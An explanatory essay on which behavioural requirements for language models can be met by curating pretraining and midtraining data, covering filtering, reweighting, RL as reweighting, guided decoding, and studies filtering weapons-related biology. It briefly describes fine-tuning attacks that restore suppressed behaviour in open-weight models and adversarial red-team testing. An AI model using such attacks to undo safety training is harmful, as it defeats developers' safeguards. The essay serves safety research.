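# Which behavioural requirements can be met by data curation alone

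## What a behavioural requirement is, and where in training it can be met

A behavioural requirement is a rule about what a language model must or must not do, and under what conditions. For example, a model must not explain how to make a biological weapon, must not abuse its users, or must answer factual questions truthfully. To meet such a requirement, a developer can choose the text the model trains on, train the model further afterwards, or control its inputs and outputs while it runs. Data curation is the first of these options, and it means removing, reweighting, rewriting, labelling or adding documents without changing the training method.

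Some requirements concern knowledge, meaning what a model is able to state or do, and others concern propensity, meaning what it tends to do. Refusing to give instructions for biological weapons can be a matter of knowledge, because a model that lacks the relevant biology cannot give them however cleverly someone asks. Abuse is a matter of propensity, because a model that never insults anyone may still know every insult, and has to know them if a website's moderators use it to sort complaints.

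A behavioural requirement needs to define when a prohibition applies as carefully as what it prohibits. "No abusive language", for example, doesn't settle whether a model may translate a threatening letter for a lawyer or write a bully's dialogue for a novelist. A developer who leaves such cases undecided cannot test whether the model complies, and a model that refuses both requests fails to help people with legitimate needs.

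### How a language model is made

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Software splits a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, to make the token that actually follows more probable. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The quality of the passage does not affect the penalty, so an equally wrong prediction receives the same penalty in a string of insults as in a textbook.

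According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, the model may answer it or may add four more questions, as in an exam paper.

Midtraining comes next and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on second-hand evidence, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still lacks a standard definition. Developers use the stage to raise the quality of the data and to lengthen the passages a model can handle at once (Mo, Shi and colleagues, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, 2025). Midtraining can reasonably be treated as the last part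 of pretraining, although its data often includes text already formatted as instructions and answers, which blurs the boundary with the next stage.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually by some mixture of three methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations, still by predicting the next token.
- In preference training, people or other models compare replies to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the replies that they prefer.
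- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer rewards or penalises them, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. The scorer may be a program that checks a sum, a judge model with a rubric, or a model of human preferences.

Reinforcement learning can directly penalise a sentence that the model has just produced, which matters for prohibitions. In pretraining, next-token prediction makes the sentences in the training text more likely, and everything else becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. Developers do most of their safety training during reinforcement learning, as *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) observes, although a growing body of research moves some of it into pretraining.

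Inference-time control acts while the finished model runs and does not change its weights. A developer can add standing instructions to the start of every conversation, restrict which tokens the model may produce, run classifiers on the input and output, or decide who gets access. These controls are part of the system around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat interface, content processing and web access.

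A model can meet a requirement that the system built around it fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that a model trained without some dangerous capability may still acquire it through an online search tool. A system can also meet a requirement that its model fails, if an output filter blocks the offending text.

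### One developer's practice

Few developers rely on a single stage. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, in unusual detail, a recent model trained in several stages. Beam is a model for coding and reasoning with 501 billion parameters (weights), of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. The company released the weights publicly.

Reflection AI used 23.8 trillion tokens for pretraining, many of them repeats from a collection of 13.7 trillion unique tokens. Most of the curation aimed to improve quality. The company cut its web text, excluding the non-English part, from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion by removing duplicates and applying hand-built rules and classifiers. For safety, it also filtered out sexually explicit content, removed or redacted sensitive personal information, and excluded malware source code and collections of software exploits.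 Midtraining then used 950 billion tokens in two steps, with an emphasis on code, science and long documents.

After that Reflection AI trained two separate models from the midtrained one. One learned to carry out long tasks with tools. The other, which the company calls the alignment teacher, learned safety, accuracy and the following of instructions. Its safety training began with supervised fine-tuning:

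1. A model with the company's safety policy in its instructions wrote several candidate answers to each request, with the reasoning behind them.
2. A judge model threw out the answers that complied with harmful requests, and also those that refused harmless ones.
3. Another model rewrote the surviving reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy.
4. The alignment teacher trained on the results without seeing the policy at all.

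These examples made up only 1.6% of the fine-tuning set. The company then used reinforcement learning, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. A judge passed responses that refused or redirected the harmful tasks and responses that answered the harmless ones. Finally, the company trained a single model to take on the abilities of both.

To meet its requirement on malware and hacking, Reflection AI removed text from the training data and later trained the model to refuse. Using both methods is sensible, but nobody can tell from the finished model how much each contributes to its restraint. To separate their effects, researchers have to train models that differ only in their data.

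### Five ways to curate training text

A developer who wants a model to use less abusive language and finds a forum thread full of insults in the training data has five options. Each corresponds to a published method, though not all of these methods target abuse.

- **Filter.** The developer deletes the thread because a classifier or word list has flagged it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, describe filters that work by web address, by word list and by trained classifier, often in combination.
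- **Reweight.** The thread stays but counts for less, or better threads count for more. Reflection AI sorted its English web text into twenty tiers of quality, kept the top nine, and repeated the best of those about twice.
- **Rewrite.** A model rephrases the thread so that the argument survives and the insults do not. In Beam's midtraining data, models recast dense technical passages as tutorials and discussions.
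- **Label.** The thread stays in full, with a mark that tells the model what kind of text it is. *Beyond Safe Data* inserts a short judgment on the safety of each passage after the passage itself.
- **Add synthetic documents.** The developer has a model write new texts, perhaps stories in which an assistant meets rudeness with patience, and mixes them in. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) inserts synthetic texts into an existing training mix in this way.

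Filtering is the only one of the five that only removes text. Like labelling, it depends on telling unwanted text from the rest. Two measures show how well this is done: precision, the share of flagged text that is unwanted, and recall, the share of unwanted text that gets flagged. Both can be high when the defect is easy to define. Reflection AI built a detector for scanned pages on which the transcription software had begun to repeat itself, and measured 89.5% precision and 92.0% recall. Abuse is harder to define, and careful readers will disagree about some of it.

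### What "alone" allows

In the narrow sense, "data curation alone" means the developer may only remove training text, while in the wide sense the developer may change the text in any way, including adding to it, as long as the training method stays the same. *Alignment Pretraining* fits the wide sense because its approach requires only different documents, not a new algorithm or architecture.

Removing data can take away the examples from which a model would learn a fact or a habit, but it cannot supply examples that are missing. A requirement that a model do something, such as decline a request and explain why, needs training text that shows the behaviour, and ordinary web pages may contain little of it.

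The wide reading is hard to apply because supervised fine-tuning is also next-token prediction on carefully chosen text. If a developer moves ten thousand model conversations from fine-tuning into the last weeks of pretraining, the change could count as either data curation or early post-training. The only workable way to separate the two is by stage, so that text in the pretraining or midtraining mix counts as curation and a separate later round of training on conversations, preferences or rewards does not. This border is partly a convention, since Beam's midtraining data already included questions with worked answers and multi-turn discussions.

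"Alone" also applies only to the model being trained. Curators rely heavily on other models to grade web pages, rewrite passages and write synthetic ones, and many of those models have been post-trained.

### What it means to meet a requirement

Suppose a developer announces that its model meets the requirement "no abusive language". The announcement could mean any of four things.

The requirement could mean a low average rate of abuse in ordinary use. The developer samples everyday conversations, counts the replies that contain abuse, and finds, say, one in 100,000. That is good enough for many products, but a service with ten million replies a day would still send about a hundred abusive ones.

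It could mean a low rate on prompts that testers chose to provoke abuse. These prompts are rare in ordinary traffic, so a model can have a good average and still fail on them often. Reflection AI tested Beam on 100 conversations in each of 15 categories of harm, including hate speech and harassment, and about half of the conversations overall were adversarial. In the hate speech and harassment category, Beam refused or redirected 89.5% of the harmful requests. The company counted any attempt at an answer as a failure, even one that held back the harmful part, so not all of the remaining tenth is abuse. Such a figure also depends on the testers, because a more inventive group would have found other prompts.

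Meeting a requirement could mean that the model still behaves as required after later fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model on abusive text, and the useful measure is how much text and computing it takes to bring the abuse back. Researchers call this a fine-tuning attack when the aim is to restore behaviour the developer removed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that further training on an unrelated task may also unintentionally bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

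The requirement could also mean that the model must never give an abusive reply to any prompt. Testing cannot establish this, since the possible prompts are endless. An ordinary language model also gives every token some probability, however small, and therefore every insult too. Engineers would want something like the numerical bounds on failure that they demand of jet engines and nuclear reactors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, makes that comparison and concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurances of this kind for the most advanced models.

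Developers do not always distinguish these meanings. Reflection AI's aim is for Beam to follow a set of principles, including safety, "without exception". It then reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests across all categories, measured on a chosen set of prompts.

The four are also not ordered so that meeting a higher one means meeting those below it. A hosted service could block, without exception, every reply that contains a word from a fixed list, but someone who downloaded the same model without the block might see those words in ordinary use.

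*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that researchers do not yet understand for which types of capability data curation is effective. Which behavioural requirements can a developer meet by curating pretraining and midtraining text, either by only removing text or by also adding it, and in which of these four senses?

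## When a requirement is the same as a change of training data

In theory, training a model to obey certain behavioural requirements gives exactly the same model as training it on a suitable selection from the corpus. We can see when this happens by treating a language model as a probability distribution over whole texts. Let p(x) be the share of the training corpus that text x makes up. Let q(x) be the probability that the model produces x, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn.

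### Filters and weights

The pretraining penalties for the tokens in a text x add up to −ln q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gives that text. The average of this sum over the corpus is lowest when q(x) equals p(x), the text's share of the corpus, for every text. Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising one text above its share lowers others, and the added penalty on those texts outweighs the gain. A model trained until the average penalty can fall no further therefore generates texts in the same proportions as the corpus. This holds in the limit of infinite data, as *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) notes. Real corpora are finite, so a real model must estimate probabilities for texts that were not in its training data.

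Now suppose that every text either meets some condition C, such as "contains no abuse", or fails it. A filter keeps the texts that meet C, and p(C) is the share that it keeps. Each surviving text makes up a larger part of the smaller corpus:

p(x | C) = p(x) / p(C) if x meets C, and 0 if it does not.

The same training on the remaining texts produces p(x | C), the old distribution conditioned on C. The abusive texts are gone, and the harmless ones keep their relative frequencies, so if recipes were three times as common as sonnets among the harmless texts before, they still are.

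Reweighting generalises this. The developer multiplies the penalty on each text by a weight w(x), and the best model becomes

p(x) w(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x) w(x) over all texts and makes the probabilities add up to one. A weight of 0 deletes a text, and a weight of 2 has the effect of a second copy. *DataFlex* (2026) credits Zhao and colleagues with the observation that selecting documents is reweighting with weights of 0 and 1, while setting the mix of sources is reweighting with one weight per source.

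A requirement is thus the same as a change of training data when the desired behaviour has the form p(x) w(x) / Z for some weights w(x). The formula does not cover rewriting documents or adding synthetic ones, because these introduce texts for which p(x) was zero.

### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

The usual reinforcement learning recipe for language models is comparable to a change of training data because it penalizes the model for moving away from the one that training started with. This is true even though reinforcement learning scores what the model writes and doesn't use the corpus.

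The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over x of P(x) ln[P(x) / Q(x)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average, over texts drawn from P, of the natural log of the ratio of each text's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is measured in nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite when P can produce a text that Q never does. Swapping P and Q usually changes the value. For example, the divergence of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from a fair coin is about 0.37 nats, while the divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is about 0.51 nats.

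A developer who gives each text a reward r(x) then trains the model q to maximise

average reward − β KL(q‖p₀),

where p₀ is the starting model and β sets the price of departing from it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible model for this objective is

p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

The reward r(x) equals β ln exp(r(x)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm of the KL term, and the objective becomes β ln Z minus β times the divergence of q from the distribution above. Only the divergence depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q is that distribution, which therefore maximises the objective. Penalised reinforcement learning is thus a reweighting too, with weights of exp(r(x)/β). Without the penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring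 text.

Suppose a yes-or-no rule gives acceptable texts a reward of 1 and abusive texts a reward of 0. The target distribution then raises the probability of every acceptable text relative to every abusive one by a factor of exp(1/β). If β is one third, the factor is about 20, so the odds of abuse fall to about a twentieth of their starting value. A filter that removes a random 95% of abusive documents and keeps all the acceptable ones has the same target, since it also leaves a twentieth of the abuse. As β shrinks towards zero, the target approaches p₀(x | C), the starting model with all the unacceptable texts removed. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model and proves that it is the closest to the starting model of all the distributions that never break the rule.

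These statements describe where training would end if it ran perfectly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that such limits only suggest what happens in practice. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty brought no more true reward than stopping training early at the same distance from the starting model.

### Guided decoding, one token at a time

A developer can also leave the model alone and steer it as it writes. Bayes' rule shows what perfect steering would look like. For a prefix, meaning the text so far, and a possible next token t:

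P(t | prefix, C) = P(t | prefix) × P(C | prefix, t) / P(C | prefix).

The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary prediction. The fraction is the chance that the finished text will meet C if t comes next, divided by the chance given the prefix alone. Suppose a token has a probability of 10%, and 80% of texts with this prefix end up civil, but only 20% of those that continue with this token do. The corrected probability is 10% × 0.2/0.8, or 2.5%. A sampler that makes this correction at every step produces each whole text with probability exactly p(x | C), as if the developer had filtered the corpus and retrained the model.

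For most tokens the fraction should be close to one, because most words do not much change the chance that the text will meet the requirement. Reinforcement learning seems to produce a similar pattern. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared models before and after such training on a set of mathematics problems, giving both the same preceding tokens. Their predictions differed most at the start of the response and largely agreed after that.

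P(C | prefix, t) is hard to estimate because it depends on text that has not been written yet. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a small classifier to estimate it. They labelled finished texts by whether they had the wanted property, cut each one off at every possible point, and trained the classifier to predict the full text's label from each fragment. As the language model generated text, they multiplied its probabilities for the 200 most likely next tokens by the classifier's estimates and rescaled the results.

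In their hardest test, Yang and Klein gave the model the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, and it had to write a second line that kept the metre, rhymed and ended the sentence. GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, never succeeded. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and the guided version 44%. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45%, so the automatic checker probably rejects many good lines. Yang and Klein acknowledge that the method gives no guarantee, because the classifier only estimates and the program ignores everything outside the top 200 candidates.

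A cruder kind of steering blocks the tokens that would make the rule impossible to satisfy. It enforces the rule but does not produce the target distribution, a problem that *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) discusses for grammars. For example, if texts start with A or B equally often, and 90% of the continuations of A obey the rule but only 1% of the continuations of B do, then nearly 99% of the texts that obey the rule start with A. Blocking still leaves each opening at half, because the rule can be satisfied after either one, so half the output consists of strained continuations of B.

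### Why the routes end in different places

Filtering, penalised reinforcement learning and guided decoding can thus have the same target distribution, p(x | C). A real network often cannot represent this target exactly, so how close it gets depends on the method. According to Dymetman, even requiring a particular word may define a distribution that no ordinary next-token model can match.

When a network cannot match the target distribution exactly, the direction of the KL divergence determines which approximation it learns. Training on filtered text minimises KL(target‖model), which becomes large if the model gives too little probability to texts that the target contains. The model therefore spreads its probability to cover all of them, and may give some to forbidden texts in between. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model‖target), which becomes large if the model produces texts that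 the target excludes. This favours concentrating probability on a few texts that certainly comply.

Dymetman shows both effects in an example small enough to calculate in full. Texts are three tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of three tokens, and the last token must equal the first. The starting model follows this rule about 35% of the time. In the model being trained, the third token can depend only on the second. The version that best fits the filtered texts still produces a wide range of sequences, but follows the rule only 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty raises compliance to nearly 100%, but the model then produces a single sequence, the same token three times, in 99.6% of cases.

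The same trade-off appears at full scale. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write formal mathematical proofs, using a method that can be set anywhere between the two directions. Models trained close to the filtering direction solved the most theorems when given 256 attempts at each, while those trained close to the reinforcement-learning direction solved the most when given one.

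For prohibitions, this is an argument for reinforcement learning, which penalises every forbidden text heavily. That probably helps to explain why developers rely on it for safety. Filtering is better for keeping a model broadly knowledgeable. Neither method brings the probability of a forbidden text to zero, because ordinary language models give every text some probability.

### What the corpus and the rule must be like

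The equivalence is only useful if the wanted behaviour occurs in the corpus, because reweighting multiplies how often each behaviour occurs, and a behaviour that never occurs stays at zero. Proofs in this area assume this restriction. For example, *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that training on filtered examples raises a lower bound on the reward that reinforcement learning is meant to maximise, provided that the model writes only texts that the original source could also have produced.

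Training data can contain the parts of a behaviour without the whole, though. Yang and Klein trained their classifiers on ten million passages generated by GPT-2, which contained practically no correct couplets, so a filter for them would have kept almost nothing. They trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, which all had plenty of examples, and multiplied the estimates. This works when the parts are roughly independent. Networks combine things they have learned separately in much the same way, often but not always usefully.

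It must also be possible to tell from a single text whether it meets the rule, because filters and weights act on one document at a time, as do most scorers in reinforcement learning. One text is enough to check "contains no slur", but not "recommends equally qualified applicants at the same rate, whatever their names", since each letter of recommendation may be unobjectionable while the collection is biased. A developer can still count recommendations across the corpus and choose weights that equalise the rates, but a classifier that processes each document separately cannot detect the bias. Requirements about knowledge can fail for a related reason, if a model can infer the forbidden fact from many texts that are each harmless.

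Some rules depend on facts outside the text. A page on how to pick a lock is the same whether the reader is a locksmith or a burglar, so no weight given to the page in training can implement a rule that permits one and forbids the other. The developer has to control access or write the circumstances into the text.

### Whether weights still count in a large network

The derivation assumes that a weight of 10 makes a text matter ten times as much in the finished model, which is doubtful for large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 pictures of each, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training the weights had the expected effect, and classifiers trained with a heavy weight on dogs tended to label pictures as dogs. After enough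 passes through the data, the effect disappeared for most ratios. Models with different weights then agreed on 82% of the test pictures, about as often as models that differed only in their random starting points. A language model they fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases behaved the same way, although it took over 100 passes to settle, whereas three or four are normal.

The effect of the weights fades because they matter only when fitting some examples means getting others wrong. A small model has to make some mistakes, and the weights determine where. A network large enough to get every training example right avoids this trade-off. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a version of the argument for simple classifiers in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating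 Classifiers?*. Training on data that a straight boundary can separate ends at the boundary with the widest margin on both sides. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to listing it three times, which does not move that boundary.

They blame the standard penalty, not the size of the network. The penalty on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as the model grows more confident, so eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the classifier. A penalty that shrinks more slowly restored the influence of the example weights and raised test accuracy by up to 9%. But Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that a broad family of reweighting methods gives results close to those of unweighted training. They also proved that regularisation (a penalty on large network weights) makes no real difference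 unless it is strong enough to lower accuracy on the training set.

Removing examples does work. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class instead of giving it less weight, the classifiers kept a clear bias towards the other class. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that removing examples from the majority group helped large networks with minority cases, while giving the minority more weight had not.

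These results are about classifiers, where a picture of a cat has one right label, so how far they apply to pretraining is a matter of judgment. In text, a phrase such as "I think that" has thousands of reasonable continuations, which compete for probability however large the network is. Pretraining also makes few passes over the data: Reflection AI's Beam was trained on each unique token fewer than two times on average, while the effect of weights in the experiments faded over a hundred or more passes. Weights in pretraining should therefore mostly have the effect the formula predicts. They are least reliable when the developer repeats a small set of documents many times, which is what a large weight on a rare kind of text amounts to.

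### A filter that leaves the worst case almost untouched

A made-up corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 20,000 of them toxic, illustrates what the formula implies for a requirement that has to hold on particular prompts. Of the toxic documents, 18,000 have a hostile opening, such as an insult in the first line of a thread. Another 2,000 documents also open this way but are harmless because somebody answers the insult calmly. The developer's filter flags 95% of toxic documents, whether or not they have a hostile opening, and never flags a harmless one.

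| Kind of document | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, hostile opening | 18,000 | 900 |
| Toxic, other opening | 2,000 | 100 |
| Harmless, hostile opening | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless, other opening | 978,000 | 978,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 981,000 |

Filtering reduces the share of toxic documents from 2% to about 0.1%, and a model trained to convergence on the filtered corpus would write toxic text at that rate when sampled without a prompt. Given a hostile opening, the same model would continue with toxic text in 900 cases out of 2,900, or 31%, down from 90% before filtering. Measuring only the average would therefore show a twentyfold improvement, while users who provoke the model would see a threefold one.

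Both figures follow from the filter dividing the odds of toxicity by 20 after every opening. The overall odds fall from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 1,000, but the odds after hostile openings start at nine to one, and a twentieth of that is still a probability of about 31%. To bring the rate after hostile openings down to 1%, the filter would need a recall of about 99.9%.

In theory, reinforcement learning would do no better with the same classifier as its scorer. The toxic texts that the classifier misses would earn full reward and remain in the target, which would again have a toxic rate of 31% after a hostile opening. In practice, reinforcement learning has the advantage that the developer chooses the prompts. Hostile openings can make up half of the training conversations even if they begin only 2% of the corpus, and human testers can concentrate on the scorer's mistakes in those conversations.

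The calculation also depends on the 2,000 harmless documents. Without them, a perfect filter would have removed every hostile opening from the corpus, and we could not use the formula to predict how the model responds to one. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Position* that two models can predict the training text equally well, even with unlimited data, and still respond differently to a prompt that never occurs in it.

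They demonstrated this on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. A model trained on these strings never sees a prompt like abaa, which already breaks the pattern. For 43.7% of such prompts, it still added letters to even out the numbers of a's and b's. Two other models, one given extra helpful examples and the other misleading ones, predicted ordinary strings just as well but had very different success rates on the broken ones. A network's behaviour in such cases comes from its architecture and training procedure, which the developer has not chosen with the requirement in mind.

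Prompts that are merely very rare pose nearly the same problem. If one document in a million opens in a certain way, an error of 5 nats in the model's continuations of those openings adds only 0.000005 nats to the average penalty, which is too little to notice in the training curve. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. However closely a model is required to match the training distribution, some model meets that requirement but lacks this ability.

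Filtering can therefore work against a requirement about how a model responds to provocation. It removes the provocations along with the bad responses, so the examples of responding well are lost too.

### How far selection can move a model

The KL divergence puts a price on every filter. If the filter keeps a share a of the text, every surviving document becomes 1/a times as frequent as before, so the average log ratio between new and old is

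KL(p(x | C)‖p(x)) = ln(1/a).

If 2% of documents are toxic, removing them with a perfect filter shifts the distribution by 0.02 nats. A shift of 3 nats means keeping 5% of the corpus, and a shift of 10 nats means keeping one document in about 22,000. Filtering therefore discards almost no data when it excludes something rare, but nearly all of it when it keeps only something rare.

A filter of 3 nats would have reduced Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens to roughly 680 billion, fewer than Reflection AI used for midtraining alone. A filter of 10 nats would have left about 620 million, too few to teach a large model much. The remaining data would also be unbalanced, since a filter that keeps only conversations in which someone firmly but kindly refuses a dangerous request removes nearly all the chemistry, French and tax law.

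Using softer weights instead of a filter does not avoid the need for more data. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that reweighting samples from one distribution to stand in for another takes about exp(KL) samples. That number is sufficient and roughly necessary when the log ratios cluster near their average. For a filter, exp(KL) is 1/a. With fewer samples, a few heavily weighted texts dominate, or the texts that matter are missing from the collection. Generating texts from the finished model and discarding those that break the rule also takes about exp(KL) attempts per accepted text, which is about 20 at 3 nats and 22,000 at 10.

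Small changes of style can add up to a divergence of 10 nats over a document. The divergence between two distributions over texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) sets out. A change of 0.01 nats per token, which a reader might not notice in a single sentence, therefore comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Only one document in thousands happens to be written in that style throughout. Selecting 20-token passages instead would require only 0.2 nats and keep 82% of the text, but a model trained on such fragments would learn little about sustaining an argument.

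Selecting in several rounds can take fewer candidates than selecting once, if the model is retrained and writes new text between rounds. If a developer wants texts so good that only one in 8,000 qualifies, a single selection needs 8,000 candidates for every text it keeps. The developer could instead keep the best 5%, retrain the model on them, have it write a new batch, and repeat this twice with stricter standards. If each retraining succeeds completely, three rounds with 20 candidates each take 60 candidates per text kept. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar loop, in which people choose their favourite from a set of generated samples and the next model trains on the favourites. With very large sets to choose from, t rounds lead to the same distribution as reinforcement learning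 with β equal to 1/t. The loop goes beyond filtering because every round adds synthetic documents. It also loses variety as it converges on the best output that the first model had any chance of producing.

Writing the missing documents is simpler than reweighting. In the corpus of hostile openings, 900 toxic documents and 2,000 calm ones remained after filtering. To reduce the toxic rate after a hostile opening to 1% by reweighting, each calm document would have to count about 45 times, and reweighting is least reliable when it repeats a small set heavily. Adding 87,100 new documents in which someone meets hostility calmly gives the same rate without repetition. If the corpus had contained no calm responses, reweighting could not have produced any, and a person or another model would have had to write them.

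## Not knowing a dangerous subject: weapons-related biology

Filtering is best suited to requirements that a model not know something, because the developer only has to remove text, not teach good behaviour. The most detailed public test of such a requirement is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch on versions of the same corpus with and without biology that could help someone make a weapon. They worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

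The team tested knowledge of weapons indirectly, which allowed them to be fairly open about their data and results. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on neighbouring subjects such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses. Specialists wrote the questions so that the answers would be harmless in themselves but would indicate whether a model has the background for dangerous work. The benchmark comes with 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology. The first group defines the forget domain, the subject the filter should remove from the model. General biology belongs to the retain domain, everything the model should still be good at.

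### A word list, then a classifier

The pretraining corpus contained about 410 million web documents, so the team needed a first check that used almost no compute. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the forget-domain papers, then confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. Dropping terms that were too common in general biology left 6,178, and they treated any document containing at least two of these as suspect.

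On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the forget-domain documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged to that domain. This is because the list includes words like "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", and many harmless medical texts contain two such terms.

The second stage reduces these false alarms. A small classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, checks only the documents that the word list flagged. Most of the labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team had a model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the subject in other forms. The filter removes a whole document if the classifier gives any part of it more than about a 1% chance of belonging to the forget domain.

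Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computing as training one model. About half of that went into generating examples for the classifier.

O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two versions of the filter:

- The strong filter uses the word list alone and removes everything it flags. This eliminated 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents.
- The weak filter treats the pretraining data in the same way but adds the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The team filled the gap with documents that the classifier had cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

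Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion were midtraining data with extra science and worked instructions. The filtered models trained on a small amount of text more than once to reach the same total. None of the models went through post-training, so a low score reflects missing knowledge rather than trained refusal.

### Removing the questions that a model can guess

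The standard version of WMDP-Bio exaggerates what a model knows. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the options without the questions.

A filtered model can use the same tricks, because it can learn without virology papers that the longest and most carefully worded option is often right. The team therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. The model with the weak filter scored 57% on the guessable questions and 34% on the others.

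They also prepared a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. A program measures the probability the model gives each answer, adjusts it for length, and counts the answer with the highest result as the model's choice.

A filter might also lower scores by removing exam-style text, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two percentage points on the cleaned questions, so the gap between them remained.

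### What the filtered models knew

The scores below are for the two filters and for the same model trained on unfiltered data. Chance is 25% on both forget-domain tests.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget domain, cleaned multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Forget domain, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
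| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag (the most plausible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than chance, and the weakly filtered model scored within two points of chance. With the options visible, the weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, leaving nine points. Those nine points probably come more from guessing by comparing the options than from knowledge of viruses, since most of the lead disappears when the options are hidden.

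Performance in the retain domain fell only slightly. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. Scores on high-school and college biology, which the team measured separately, also showed only minor losses. Each column describes a single trained model, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance variation in training. The seven-point gain on LAMBADA is hard to explain as a benefit of removing virology and should not count in the filter's favour.

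These results come from a filter that was unusually well matched to the test, because its word list and most of its classifier's examples came from the same collection of papers as the questions. A developer without such a collection would have to assemble one first, and would be more likely to miss documents that discuss the subject in different words.

### Anthropic's experiment and its 33% reduction

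Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

Filtering reduced accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, or by 2.9 percentage points. Chance on these four-option questions is 25%, so filtering cut the model's lead over chance from 8.7 points to 5.8. The reported 33% "relative" reduction is the drop in that lead. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

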